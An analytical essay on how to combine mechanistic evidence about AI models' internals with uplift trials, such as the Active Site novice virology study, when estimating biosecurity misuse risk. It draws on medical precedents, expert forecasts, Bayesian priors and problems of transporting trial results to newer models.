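The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known warning against trusting a plausible mechanism. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent sudden deaths. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 people assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo.

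The philosopher Jeremy Howick and others take the case to show that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts this reading with Bennett Holman's. Holman argues that the drug industry's financial interests heavily biased the evidence, and concludes that the case isn't a sufficient reason to prefer statistical evidence in general.

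Industry influence may explain why people accepted the mechanism too readily, but a doctor with no financial interest could have made the same mistake. A better reply is that researchers had tested only part of the mechanism. They knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats, because they checked this in every patient before random assignment, but not whether suppressing the beats would save lives or whether the drugs had other effects that might kill people. Evidential pluralism would have required evidence on both points, and a trial was probably the most practical way to get it.

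The number of extra beats is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. A model's score on a virology test plays a similar role in estimates of uplift, so CAST is a good reason not to treat evidence of a model's ability as evidence of users' success.

People have also misused the CAST result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the trial justified a strong warning about flecainide for people who have had heart attacks and whose hearts pump poorly, but argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to other conditions, including diseases of the heart muscle and stable coronary disease, without direct evidence. CAST enrolled people who had survived a heart attack within the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. Deciding whether its result applies to someone with a different disease requires some idea of why the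 drugs killed people, which was unknown according to the trial's report. Similarly, a null result for novices using 2025 models doesn't show what experts could do with newer ones.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years and still aren't certain why it works. If they had required an explanation first, patients would have gone without both drugs. Theories have also supported some bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. On this view, medical knowledge is too incomplete for explanations to deserve much trust, and careful testing matters far more.

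Drug development gives a rough measure of how often plausible explanations fail. Most drugs that enter development have a plausible mechanism, yet about nine in ten never win approval, and about half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. A chemical chosen at random would presumably do much worse, so a plausible mechanism is some evidence that a drug will work. It might raise the chance of success from almost nothing to one in ten, which is a big improvement but still far too low to replace a trial.

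Aspirin is a problem for the strong version of the Russo-Williamson thesis but not for the weak one. Reliable pain relief in careful trials is good evidence that some mechanism exists, and the weak version doesn't require anyone to know its details. But this defence weakens the thesis considerably, because a sufficiently good trial can then sometimes establish a cause by itself. If trials of uplift were large, frequent and relevant to every kind of user, there would be little need to look inside the models.

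Knowledge of mechanism matters more for AI models than for aspirin because the models change. An aspirin tablet made next year will contain the same chemical as one made today, so doctors can keep relying on old trials. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the new one may have different training data, better reasoning and access to new tools, so the results of a trial on the old model may no longer apply.

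### Motivated reasoning

People who want to reach a particular conclusion can often find a mechanism to support it. Jones and colleagues describe several versions of this objection and defend evidential pluralism against them. The philosopher Miriam Solomon warns that accounts of mechanisms often seem complete when they aren't, because other mechanisms can interfere at any point. Howick fears that giving mechanisms more weight would help drug companies avoid rigorous trials. Andreoletti and Teira argue that a simple rule, such as approving a drug after two positive trials, is harder to manipulate than a general standard that requires judgement.

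The US Food and Drug Administration gave the drug aducanumab accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence that critics consider weak, and its maker later abandoned the drug. Jones and colleagues cite the case as a concern that defenders of mechanistic evidence need to answer.

Their main answer is that reviewers can check mechanistic studies for bias just as they check trials. Reviewers can search for all relevant studies rather than choosing the convenient ones, and give less weight to those with obvious flaws. Trials and mechanistic studies also tend to go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is more convincing than agreement between several studies with the same weakness. Jones and colleagues add that drug companies may be less likely to fund mechanistic studies than trials, which would reduce one source of bias.

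The paper's worked example is only partly reassuring. It is an assessment, by two of the paper's authors, of face-mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. A systematic review that included 18 randomised trials had found that masks made little or no difference to the spread of infection. The assessors treated this result as inconclusive because of flaws in the trials, then combined it with observational and laboratory studies and concluded that mandates work. They may be right, but a critic could say that they used their freedom to set aside inconvenient trials, which is the problem the example was supposed to address.

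Several of these safeguards are harder to apply to frontier AI. Academic researchers can train and examine small models, but usually only the developer has full access to the largest ones. A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in finding that it lacks a dangerous ability. If the same company supplies the evidence about the model's internals and runs the uplift trial, the biases in the two sources aren't independent. The argument that companies are less likely to fund mechanistic research may therefore be backwards for AI.

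The Active Site trial had protections that internal studies could copy. Hong and colleagues registered the trial's design before participants started work. They registered the analysis plan after the trial began, but before they knew which results came from which group. Two funders each had one representative on the advisory board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that major AI developers belong to. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

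A developer could likewise announce in advance which internal tests it would run, which results would count as evidence that an ability was missing, and how much each result would change its estimate of uplift. It could also let outside researchers repeat the tests. These steps would still require judgement, but they would make it much harder to invent an explanation after a disappointing trial result.

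### How well experts predicted the trial

If expert knowledge of biology produced good predictions of uplift, that would be a strong reason to give it weight. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. The table shows median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks, and the risk ratio implied by each pair of medians.

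| Group | Internet only | With models | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were the furthest from the actual success rates. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, while the virologists' forecast implied about 31 successes and the superforecasters' median implied about 12. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

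The ranking of the groups is uncertain because they were small. Forecasts for people with models did not differ significantly between virologists and everyone else (P = 0.065), or between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined (P = 0.239). When the institute repeatedly resampled its data, the same order of groups appeared in over 75% of the samples. It therefore seems more likely than not that superforecasters were better at predicting success rates in this trial, but one trial can't show that they generally are.

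The virologists' forecasts also look much better when judged on uplift instead of success rates. Their medians imply a risk ratio of 1.33, which is closer to the observed 0.79 than the superforecasters' 1.98 and almost identical to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated by pooling all five tasks. The match may be a coincidence, and the ratio of two median forecasts may not be the ratio a typical virologist expected. All three implied ratios fall within the trial's wide 95% interval, so the trial doesn't rule out any of them.

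The virologists badly underestimated how difficult novices would find the work, with or without AI. They may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, or not realized how hard it is to work without a teacher. Either way, their mistake was about how well novices would carry out the work, which evidence from inside a model can't reveal. The survey is therefore a reason for caution about using subject expertise to predict success, but it didn't test whether knowing a model's training data or internal workings would improve forecasts of uplift.

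Overestimating effects is also common outside biology. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well. If the same is true of uplift, lowering experts' forecasts would be better than ignoring them.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

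Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial were most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Ten of them were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists.

Forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk much less than their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus. The modest reduction in outbreak risk seems reasonable because the trial concerned novices using the models of 2025, while the outbreak question concerned 2028 and included accidents in which AI might play no part.

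Their estimates of outbreak risk also became much closer. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. But before the second survey, forecasters saw one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group.

### Rules for combining the evidence on cancer

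The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has to decide which substances and other exposures cause cancer. It can't run trials that expose people to suspected carcinogens, and studies of people already exposed are often inconclusive. IARC (2019) sets out how its working groups combine human studies with animal experiments and evidence about mechanisms. Strong mechanistic evidence has played an increasing part in its decisions since 1991, according to a later IARC volume.

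Separate subgroups of experts assess each type of evidence before the whole group meets. They grade the human and animal evidence as sufficient, limited or inadequate, or as suggesting that the substance doesn't cause cancer. They grade the mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. The experts then use a table of rules to combine the grades into an overall classification of "carcinogenic to humans" (Group 1), "probably carcinogenic" (Group 2A), "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B) or "not classifiable" (Group 3).

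Sufficient evidence from human studies puts a substance in Group 1, whatever the mechanistic evidence. When the human evidence is only limited, mechanistic evidence can change the classification. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a substance with limited evidence in humans also goes in Group 1 because it has sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. Working groups can depart from the rules in exceptional cases if they explain why.

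Mechanistic evidence can also weaken the case against a substance. Some tumours in laboratory animals arise through processes that don't operate in humans, so the working group considers whether the tumours in the animal studies arose this way. Internal evidence could similarly lower estimates of uplift. For example, assessors could discount a model's high score on a biology test if this evidence showed that the model had used a shortcut, such as picking the longest answer.

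IARC's experts check whether a substance has any of ten characteristics that known human carcinogens often have, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system. This is meant to keep them from focusing too much on one favourite theory. They don't have to agree on a complete explanation of how the substance causes cancer. They give more weight to evidence from exposed people and human tissue than from other experimental systems.

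The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical companies, objects that these characteristics can't distinguish carcinogens from other substances. Its members have a financial interest, but a characteristic is useful only if it is more common among carcinogens than among other substances. IARC urges caution about oxidative stress, a type of chemical damage to cells, because substances that don't cause cancer can also produce it. Anyone listing warning signs inside AI models would need to check them for this too. For example, a detector that recognises medical text would be a poor sign of medical ability, because Rathi and Radford found that it worked almost as well in models that had scored around chance on medical exams.

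IARC's evaluations take considerable time and expertise. Williamson describes a March 2018 meeting that assessed three chemicals. Including staff and invited specialists, six people worked on exposure, ten on human studies, four on animal studies and 15 on mechanisms. Preparations took about a year, the meeting lasted eight days, and the participants then spent over a year finalising the report. IARC has completed more than a thousand evaluations, so the work is feasible, but an AI model could be obsolete before an assessment this long was finished.

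Williamson and his colleagues propose a less demanding procedure, in which reviewers fully assess mechanistic studies only if the other studies don't settle the question. This would suit uplift reasonably well, because a large, recent trial could settle what a particular model does for a particular group of users. Assessors could then concentrate on internal evidence where trials were small, old or missing.

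A misuse assessment also needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which IARC's rules would not provide. IARC classifies by how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not by how many cancers it causes, and attaches no numerical meaning to "probably" or "possibly". Two substances in Group 1 can therefore pose very different risks. From a similar classification for AI, a developer could learn that a model almost certainly gives some uplift, but not whether the risk ratio was 1.1 or 5.

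## Turning knowledge of mechanism into a prior

A prior includes an effect size, which IARC's categories omit, and a range around it. To base a prior on knowledge of a model's internals, an assessor has to work out from that knowledge how much the model changes a user's chance of success. That chance also depends on everything else the user's attempt requires.

### The links as a chain of probabilities

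Ability, elicitation, recognition and execution each have a probability, conditional on the earlier links holding. Suppose that elicitation succeeds 80% of the time, recognition 50% and execution 30%. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of success if the model has the ability. If there is a 50% chance that it does, the whole chain succeeds 6% of the time.

Strong evidence that the model has the ability might raise that 0.5 to 0.95, which raises the chain's chance of success to 11.4%. Strong evidence that it lacks the ability might lower the 0.5 to 0.05, which reduces the chain's chance to 0.6%. Both changes are 5.4 percentage points, but evidence that the ability is absent has a much larger proportional effect, because it divides the chance of success by ten, while evidence that the ability is present slightly less than doubles it.

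To turn the chain into a risk ratio, we also need to account for people who would succeed without the model. We assume that 5% would, and that the model gives everyone a second, independent route to success. The table shows the risk ratios for different chances that the model has the ability and that the user's three links hold.

| User's three links combined | Ability 0.05 | Ability 0.5 | Ability 0.95 |
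|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| 0.12 | 1.11 | 2.14 | 3.17 |
| 0.50 | 1.48 | 5.75 | 10.0 |

If the model probably lacks the ability, the risk ratio stays below 1.5 even for very capable users. If it almost certainly has the ability, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 10, depending on the users. Evidence of absence therefore justifies a narrow prior close to 1, while evidence of presence justifies a higher but much wider one. (The table leaves out bad advice, which could push the ratio below 1.)

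Web search can undo most of the effect of a missing ability. If the model has a 5% chance of knowing what it needs, but can find and use the missing information 80% of the time, the probability of the first link rises to 81% and that of the whole chain to 9.7%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. An assessor should therefore treat an ability as absent only after testing the model with the tools its users will have.

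Another common mistake is to multiply average success rates as if the links were independent. Hong and colleagues avoided this when planning the Active Site trial. In their pilot simulations, the internet group's chances on the three core tasks were 53%, 58.5% and 42%, which multiply to 13%. But someone who succeeds at one laboratory task is more likely than average to succeed at another, so the researchers assumed a moderate correlation between two of the tasks and estimated an 18.8% chance of succeeding at all three.

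The same simulations predicted that the models would help most with the second core task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. In the trial, the models often gave wrong advice on this task and brought no improvement. Asking the models before the trial to make the task's main planning decision would have been an easy test of the ability link and would probably have lowered the forecast.

### How much one link can narrow the range

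An assessor won't know any of these probabilities exactly. Suppose the 95% range for each of the four links runs from half the best guess to double it, and the uncertainties are independent. The range for the whole chain then runs from about a quarter of the best guess to four times it, because variances add on a logarithmic scale and four equal uncertainties make a range twice as wide as one. Learning the ability link's probability exactly would narrow the chain's range only to a factor of 3.3 either way.

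Learning about the ability link is far more useful when it is very unclear whether the model has the ability. If that link alone were uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the whole chain would be uncertain by a factor of about 13, and learning the ability exactly would again reduce that to 3.3. Studying a model's internals is therefore most useful for a new kind of model or an untested subject, and less useful when ordinary tests have already shown that the model has the ability and the remaining uncertainty is about its users.

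### Adding the trial's result

A simple method can combine a prior for the risk ratio with a trial's evidence. It uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, where no uplift is 0, a doubling is 0.693 and a halving is −0.693, so equally strong effects in opposite directions are equally far from zero. The method assumes that the prior and the trial's evidence both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on this scale.

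In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without them completed the core tasks. The log of the risk ratio is −0.236. Its standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved the result, is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small numbers of successes, 4 and 5. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise mainly by producing more successes, which is why 153 participants yielded so little information about the main outcome.

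Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so the trial's precision is 2.36. The combined estimate follows from two rules:

posterior precision = prior precision + trial precision

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + trial precision × trial result) ÷ posterior precision

The posterior mean is thus an average of the prior mean and the trial estimate, weighted by precision. For example, a prior with a median risk ratio of 2 and a 95% range from 1 to 4 has a mean of 0.693 on the log scale. Its standard deviation is 0.354, since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Its precision is 8.0, more than three times the trial's 2.36. The posterior mean is (8.0 × 0.693 − 2.36 × 0.236) ÷ 10.36, or 0.481, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.62.

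### Three priors and one trial

That prior, which we can call prior A, might belong to someone whose evidence about the mechanism favours uplift. Prior B belongs to someone with good evidence that the model lacks the ability, and has a median of 1 and a range from 0.67 to 1.5. Prior C belongs to someone who knows nothing about the mechanism, and has a median of 1 and a range from 0.1 to 10. All three are invented for the arithmetic and are not estimates for the models in the trial.

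| Prior | Chance that the ratio exceeds 2, before the trial | Posterior median (95% range) | Chance that the ratio exceeds 2, after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mechanism favours uplift | 50% | 1.62 (0.88 to 2.98) | 25% |
| B: mechanism tells against uplift | 0.04% | 0.98 (0.66 to 1.44) | 0.01% |
| C: mechanism unknown | 28% | 0.83 (0.27 to 2.55) | 6% |

After the same trial, an assessor with prior A sees a one-in-four chance that the models at least doubled novices' success, while an assessor with prior B sees a chance of about one in 7,000. The trial halved the chance for A but changed almost nothing for B, who had already all but ruled out a doubling. If B cited the trial as the reason for being so sure, B would be attributing to the trial a conclusion that came from the prior.

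If the trial had been ten times as large and found the same success rates, its precision would have been 23.6 instead of 2.36. The chance of a ratio above 2 would then fall below 0.01% under all three priors. The posterior medians would still differ, at 1.00 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.80 for C, but those differences would change hardly anyone's decision. The choice of prior matters so much because the actual trial produced only nine successes.

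Prior C puts too much probability on large drops in novices' success, although it looks like the modest choice. It gives a 28% chance that the models would cut novices' success by more than half, and the trial lowers this only to 18%. Models do give bad advice, but participants could ignore them and watch the same videos as everyone else, so a drop that large seems much less likely. Anyone who finds those figures implausible already knows something about the user pathway, and that knowledge belongs in the prior. A wide prior that put less probability on large drops would be more sensible, and would give a higher chance of moderate uplift than C does.

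The normal approximation is rough when the counts are this small. Its 95% interval for the trial alone runs from 0.22 to 2.83, while the method Hong and colleagues used gives 0.24 to 2.62. Treating the nine successes as events that could each have fallen in either group gives posterior chances of about 26% for A and 7% for C, so the approximation introduces little error here. If either group has no successes, the approximation fails because the formula for the standard error divides by zero, and an assessor would need to use the counts directly.

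The choice of which result to use matters more. Using Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core sequence, 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), would lower A's chance of a doubling to about 14%, even though 1.32 is higher than 0.79. This is because the pooled estimate is over four times as precise, so it gets more weight against a prior centred on 2. That precision depends on the assumption that the models had similar effects on all five tasks.

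That assumption acts as a prior too. Hong and colleagues otherwise used vague priors, which statisticians call "weakly informative", and compared four versions of their model by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Versions that allowed for differences in skill between participants predicted clearly better. Treating the tasks separately worked almost as well as pooling them, with scores of −310.8 and −309.0 respectively, where higher is better. The overall estimate was similar across versions, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

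The data did little to settle that choice, but knowledge of mechanism could help. If models failed on the second core task because they got one planning decision wrong, there is little reason to expect the same effect on tasks that don't involve such a decision. An assessor might pool the tasks where the models gave sound instructions and analyze the second core task separately. Evidence about mechanism can improve the analysis this way without anyone having to guess a number for the overall uplift.

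### Counting the same evidence twice

The method for combining a prior with a trial assumes that they rest on separate evidence. Suppose someone starts with prior C, lowers it after reading that the models made no significant difference in the trial, and then combines it with the trial's result. Counting the trial twice in this way reduces the chance of a ratio above 2 from 6% to 2%, and the upper end of the 95% range from 2.5 to 1.9. The assessor then appears to have ruled out a doubling without data from any additional participants.

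It is easy to double-count evidence from transcripts. The planning errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the second core task are evidence about the mechanism, but the 31 people who made those errors are among the participants who failed in the trial. Lowering the prior because of their transcripts and then updating on the trial's result counts their failures twice.

The transcripts can inform the prior for the next trial, with an allowance for newer models that no longer make the same errors. They can also help explain the result of their own trial, or enter a larger statistical model that treats transcripts and outcomes as one dataset. The AI models' answers to the same planning questions in a separate test would not raise this problem, because they would not come from participants whose outcomes the trial also counts.

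Other cases are harder to notice. The prior for the trial can come from forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected before anyone knew the results, but not from forecasts by people who have since read about the trial. Two internal studies that use the same multiple-choice test share that test's faults, so adding their precisions would overstate how much evidence they provide. The simplest protection is to write down the prior, with a date and a list of the evidence behind it, before anyone sees the trial's data.

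### Asking experts for the numbers

No experiment directly measures how likely a model with a given ability is to help a novice, so people have to estimate that probability from the evidence they have. Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for making such estimates while limiting overconfidence and pressure to agree. Experts usually make private estimates, discuss their reasons, and then revise them privately.

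*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used one such procedure, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lay within that range. Superforecasters ran an online discussion before the second round of estimates. One ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. A study of this kind takes weeks or months.

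The results are a reason for caution about elicited priors. The researchers checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimates however capable the AI was.

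Experts disagreed much more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Still, this suggests asking experts for the probability of each link in the chain instead of a risk ratio, which has no upper limit. Their answers would also show whether two people who disagree about uplift disagree about the model or about the novices.

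The wording of the question also matters. According to the cyber study, experts asked for a best guess tend to give the value they think most likely, which can be far from the middle of their range. For prior C, the most likely risk ratio is 0.25, the median is 1 and the mean is 2. An assessor who mistook 0.25 for the median would turn a belief centred on no effect into a belief that models greatly reduce people's chances of success. Asking experts for the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below would avoid this.

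Experts can also give conditional estimates, which specify in advance how a finding about a model should change the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates relate ability directly to epidemic risk, so the fivefold rise in risk can't be read as fivefold uplift. But the same format would suit a prior for uplift. Experts could estimate the risk ratio if a model had learned virology only from filtered data, then again if it had learned from unfiltered data.

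GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines elicitation with historical cases and reference classes, which are groups of similar past events used to estimate how often something happens. Its main conclusion starts from a risk difference, an increase of ten percentage points among undergraduates in science and technical subjects. Converting a prior for the risk ratio into a risk difference requires the success rate of people without the model.

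Any elicited prior also needs some correction for forecasters' tendency to overestimate effects. In *Forecasting Social Science*, academics were only slightly more accurate than other people, so recruiting better-qualified experts may not solve the problem. For the Active Site forecasts, halving the effect on the log scale would reduce the implied risk ratio from 2.25 to 1.5. No strong evidence shows that half is the right amount, but making no correction would mean assuming that these forecasters had avoided a common error.

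Eliciting estimates from experts is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to try language models as substitutes. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives models different expert personas and has them share their reasoning and revise their estimates. In tests on cyber risk, the correlation between the panels' estimates and known benchmark results was between 0.87 and 0.95. Correlations this high mean that the panels put cases in roughly the right order, but the estimates themselves could still be wrong, since the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true value.

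### From benchmark scores to a chain of attacks

The cyber study used its experts' estimates to build a Bayesian network, which works much like the chain of four links. The network starts with a benchmark score, represented by the hardest task that the AI can complete in one attempt. The score affects the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the steps come from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

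P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

where B is the benchmark score and the vertical bar means "given that". The full model also estimates how many attackers there are, how often each tries and how much damage a successful attack causes.

To combine the estimates, a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges the experts gave. It takes all the values in each draw from the same expert, which preserves any tendency for an expert who is pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the rest. In some scenarios, the researchers left out the step of evading the target's defences to avoid counting it twice, because the probabilities for other steps already covered it.

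In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. But most of these estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as five different experts, because human experts worked through only one scenario. On that scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Together, these differences could make the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that other experts can see which ones they disagree with.

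The network assumes that a benchmark score reflects real skill, and evidence about mechanism could improve on that assumption. Suppose a model's score could reflect either real skill, which would give an attacker a 40% chance of success at each of three steps, or familiarity with similar problems, which would give only a 10% chance. If evidence from the model's internals makes real skill 70% likely, the average chance of success at each step is 31%.

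The probability of completing all three steps is 4.5%, the weighted average of 6.4% if the skill is real and 0.1% if it isn't. Multiplying the three 31% probabilities gives only 3.0%, because it treats the steps as independent when all three depend on the same skill. Including the mechanism in the network as a cause of every step would account for this automatically. It would also let a single finding about the model, such as proof that it had memorised the benchmark, change the probabilities of all the steps at once.

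Some steps would still lack good evidence. The cyber study had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, so it used tests of technical skill instead. A biological version would have the same problem with execution, because written tests measure it poorly. The ranges for such steps should be wide enough to reflect the weak evidence.

### Measuring what a mechanistic prior is worth

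Few people have tried to measure whether a prior based on a mechanism is good enough to use. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026) do so in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, for a series of decisions with feedback after each one. Their example is a simulation of chemotherapy in which a doctor chooses among eight doses of a drug that patients clear from their blood at different speeds.

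They define mechanistic information as how much the mechanistic model's recommendation reduces uncertainty about the best choice before any treatment begins. If eight doses are equally likely to be best, the initial uncertainty is 2.08 nats (units of information like bits, but based on natural logarithms). A perfect model would remove all of that uncertainty, and a useless one would remove none.

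In the simulation, a simplified model of the drug and one blood test provided 0.42 nats of information, about a fifth of the total. Adding this information as a prior to a method that learned from the results of each treatment reduced its cumulative loss over 11 treatment cycles from 3.07 to 1.66. The loss is how far the chosen doses fell short of the best ones. Following the mechanistic model's recommendation alone gave a loss of 1.83.

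The advantage of combining the two was greater when the mechanistic model was wrong. The researchers deliberately fitted it to unrepresentative groups of patients, some of whom cleared the drug unusually fast or slowly. In the worst case, the combined method's loss rose only to 1.83, while following the recommendation alone raised it to 3.60, worse than standard dosing at 2.97. This is good support for treating knowledge of mechanism as a prior that data can correct, although the patients were simulated and no AI model was involved.

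Shufaro and colleagues also argue that overall accuracy is the wrong test of a mechanistic model. A model can predict most things well and still rank two neighbouring doses in the wrong order, or it can be badly wrong in ways that don't affect the choice of dose. The same applies to studies of an AI model's internals. An accurate, detailed account of how the model does arithmetic may not change any decision about biological safeguards, while a crude finding that it can't plan one essential step might change several.

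A prior that is confident in a wrong mechanism takes a lot of evidence to correct. In one example, the prior gives an 80% probability to a dose that is wrong for the patient. The patient would have to receive the equivalent of about 30 cycles at an inferior dose before the evidence could identify the right one with 99% confidence, but the simulated course of treatment lasts only 12 cycles.

Uplift trials are much rarer than treatment cycles, so a mistaken prior could last a long time. Suppose the true risk ratio is 3, the unaided success rate is the same as in the Active Site trial, and the trial's results match the true rates exactly. To raise the posterior median above 2, a trial would need only about 23 people in each group under prior C, but about 730 under prior B, almost ten times as many as Active Site had. A mixture prior, which keeps some probability on the mechanism being misunderstood,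 would let trial data correct the mistake much sooner.

Researchers can't yet calculate how much information mechanistic studies of AI models provide about uplift. To do so, they would need a record of many models for which they had predicted uplift from internal evidence and then measured it in a trial. Shufaro and colleagues acknowledge that even in medicine, no clinical dataset shows how each patient would have responded to every dose, so outside a simulation they would need another trusted model to estimate the missing responses. For uplift, researchers could start the record by publishing two priors before each new trial, one based on the model's internals and one that ignores them. After enough trials, they could check which set of priors had given higher probability to the results.

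## Carrying a trial result over to newer models and other users

An uplift trial measures how much its participants gained from the models they used, but assessors mostly want to know about models released later. METR counted four frontier models that were released while the Active Site trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as they appeared, but GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Even the newest model in the trial was six months old when the results came out.

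Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable, or of what people could do with extra tools built on those models. They also expect novices to get better at using models.

METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test the models released in between. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. But the plan only works if developers can reverse a release. If a later trial finds large uplift, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Even with two trials a year, someone would have to judge each model released between trials using the results for an older one.

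### When a result carries over

Transport means applying a trial's result to a model, user or setting that was not in the trial. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out the assumptions that would justify transport, rather than listing reasons why it might fail, as researchers often do.

They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, and people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, nobody needs to repeat the trial:

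effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles at that age × share of New Yorkers of that age)

A trial result generally carries over to another setting when researchers know which factors change the effect and differ between the two settings, and have measured those factors in both.

A simple causal diagram for uplift has four boxes. Arrows run from "access to the model" to "sound plan" and from "sound plan" to "success". The fourth box, "laboratory experience", has arrows to both "sound plan" and "success", because experienced people ask better questions and work more carefully. Pearl and Bareinboim add a small square wherever two settings might differ. For a newer model with the same kind of novices, the square points to "sound plan". For experts with the same model, it points to "laboratory experience". Leaving a square off a box means assuming that this part of the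 process works the same way in both settings. If every box needed a square, we could learn nothing about the new setting from the old trial.

Suppose that 40% of the people in a trial who had a sound plan succeeded, and that nobody succeeded without one. If 45% of the internet group and 50% of the model group had a sound plan, the success rates were 18% and 20%, a risk ratio of 1.11. If tests then suggest that a newer model would give 80% of novices a sound plan, we can predict without a new trial that the success rate with the newer model would be 32% and the risk ratio 1.78.

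This prediction is too high if the people with sound plans were mostly the more experienced ones. The newer model would then give sound plans to people less able to carry them out, and fewer than 40% of those people would succeed. Researchers who had measured experience could avoid this error by doing the calculation separately for each experience level.

Researchers can't always tell what a measurement represents. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers have data on people's language skills but not their ages. They may need to adjust the result if the two cities differ in language skills because one has older residents, but they shouldn't if people in one city learn the language younger. The data on language skills could look identical in both cases. Years of chatbot use could mislead researchers in the same way. Novices in the next trial will probably have used chatbots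 for longer than those in 2025, but they may have spent that time on emails and homework and be no better at getting help with an experiment.

Reweighting also corrects only for differences in how common a factor is, according to Khosrowi (2019) in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. It can't correct for a factor that has a stronger effect in one population, or for a step that is missing there. A newer model that copes with vague questions would make prompting skill matter less, and an AI agent that controls an automated laboratory would remove the user's manual work. In either case, adjusting the 2025 results for the mix of users would not be enough.

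### The extrapolator's circle

To justify carrying a result over to a new setting, researchers need to know that the mechanism works similarly there. But if they knew the whole mechanism in the new setting, they would already know the effect and wouldn't need the original trial. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. For uplift, being sure that novices will respond to a new model as they did to the old one seems to require watching novices use it, which would be another trial.

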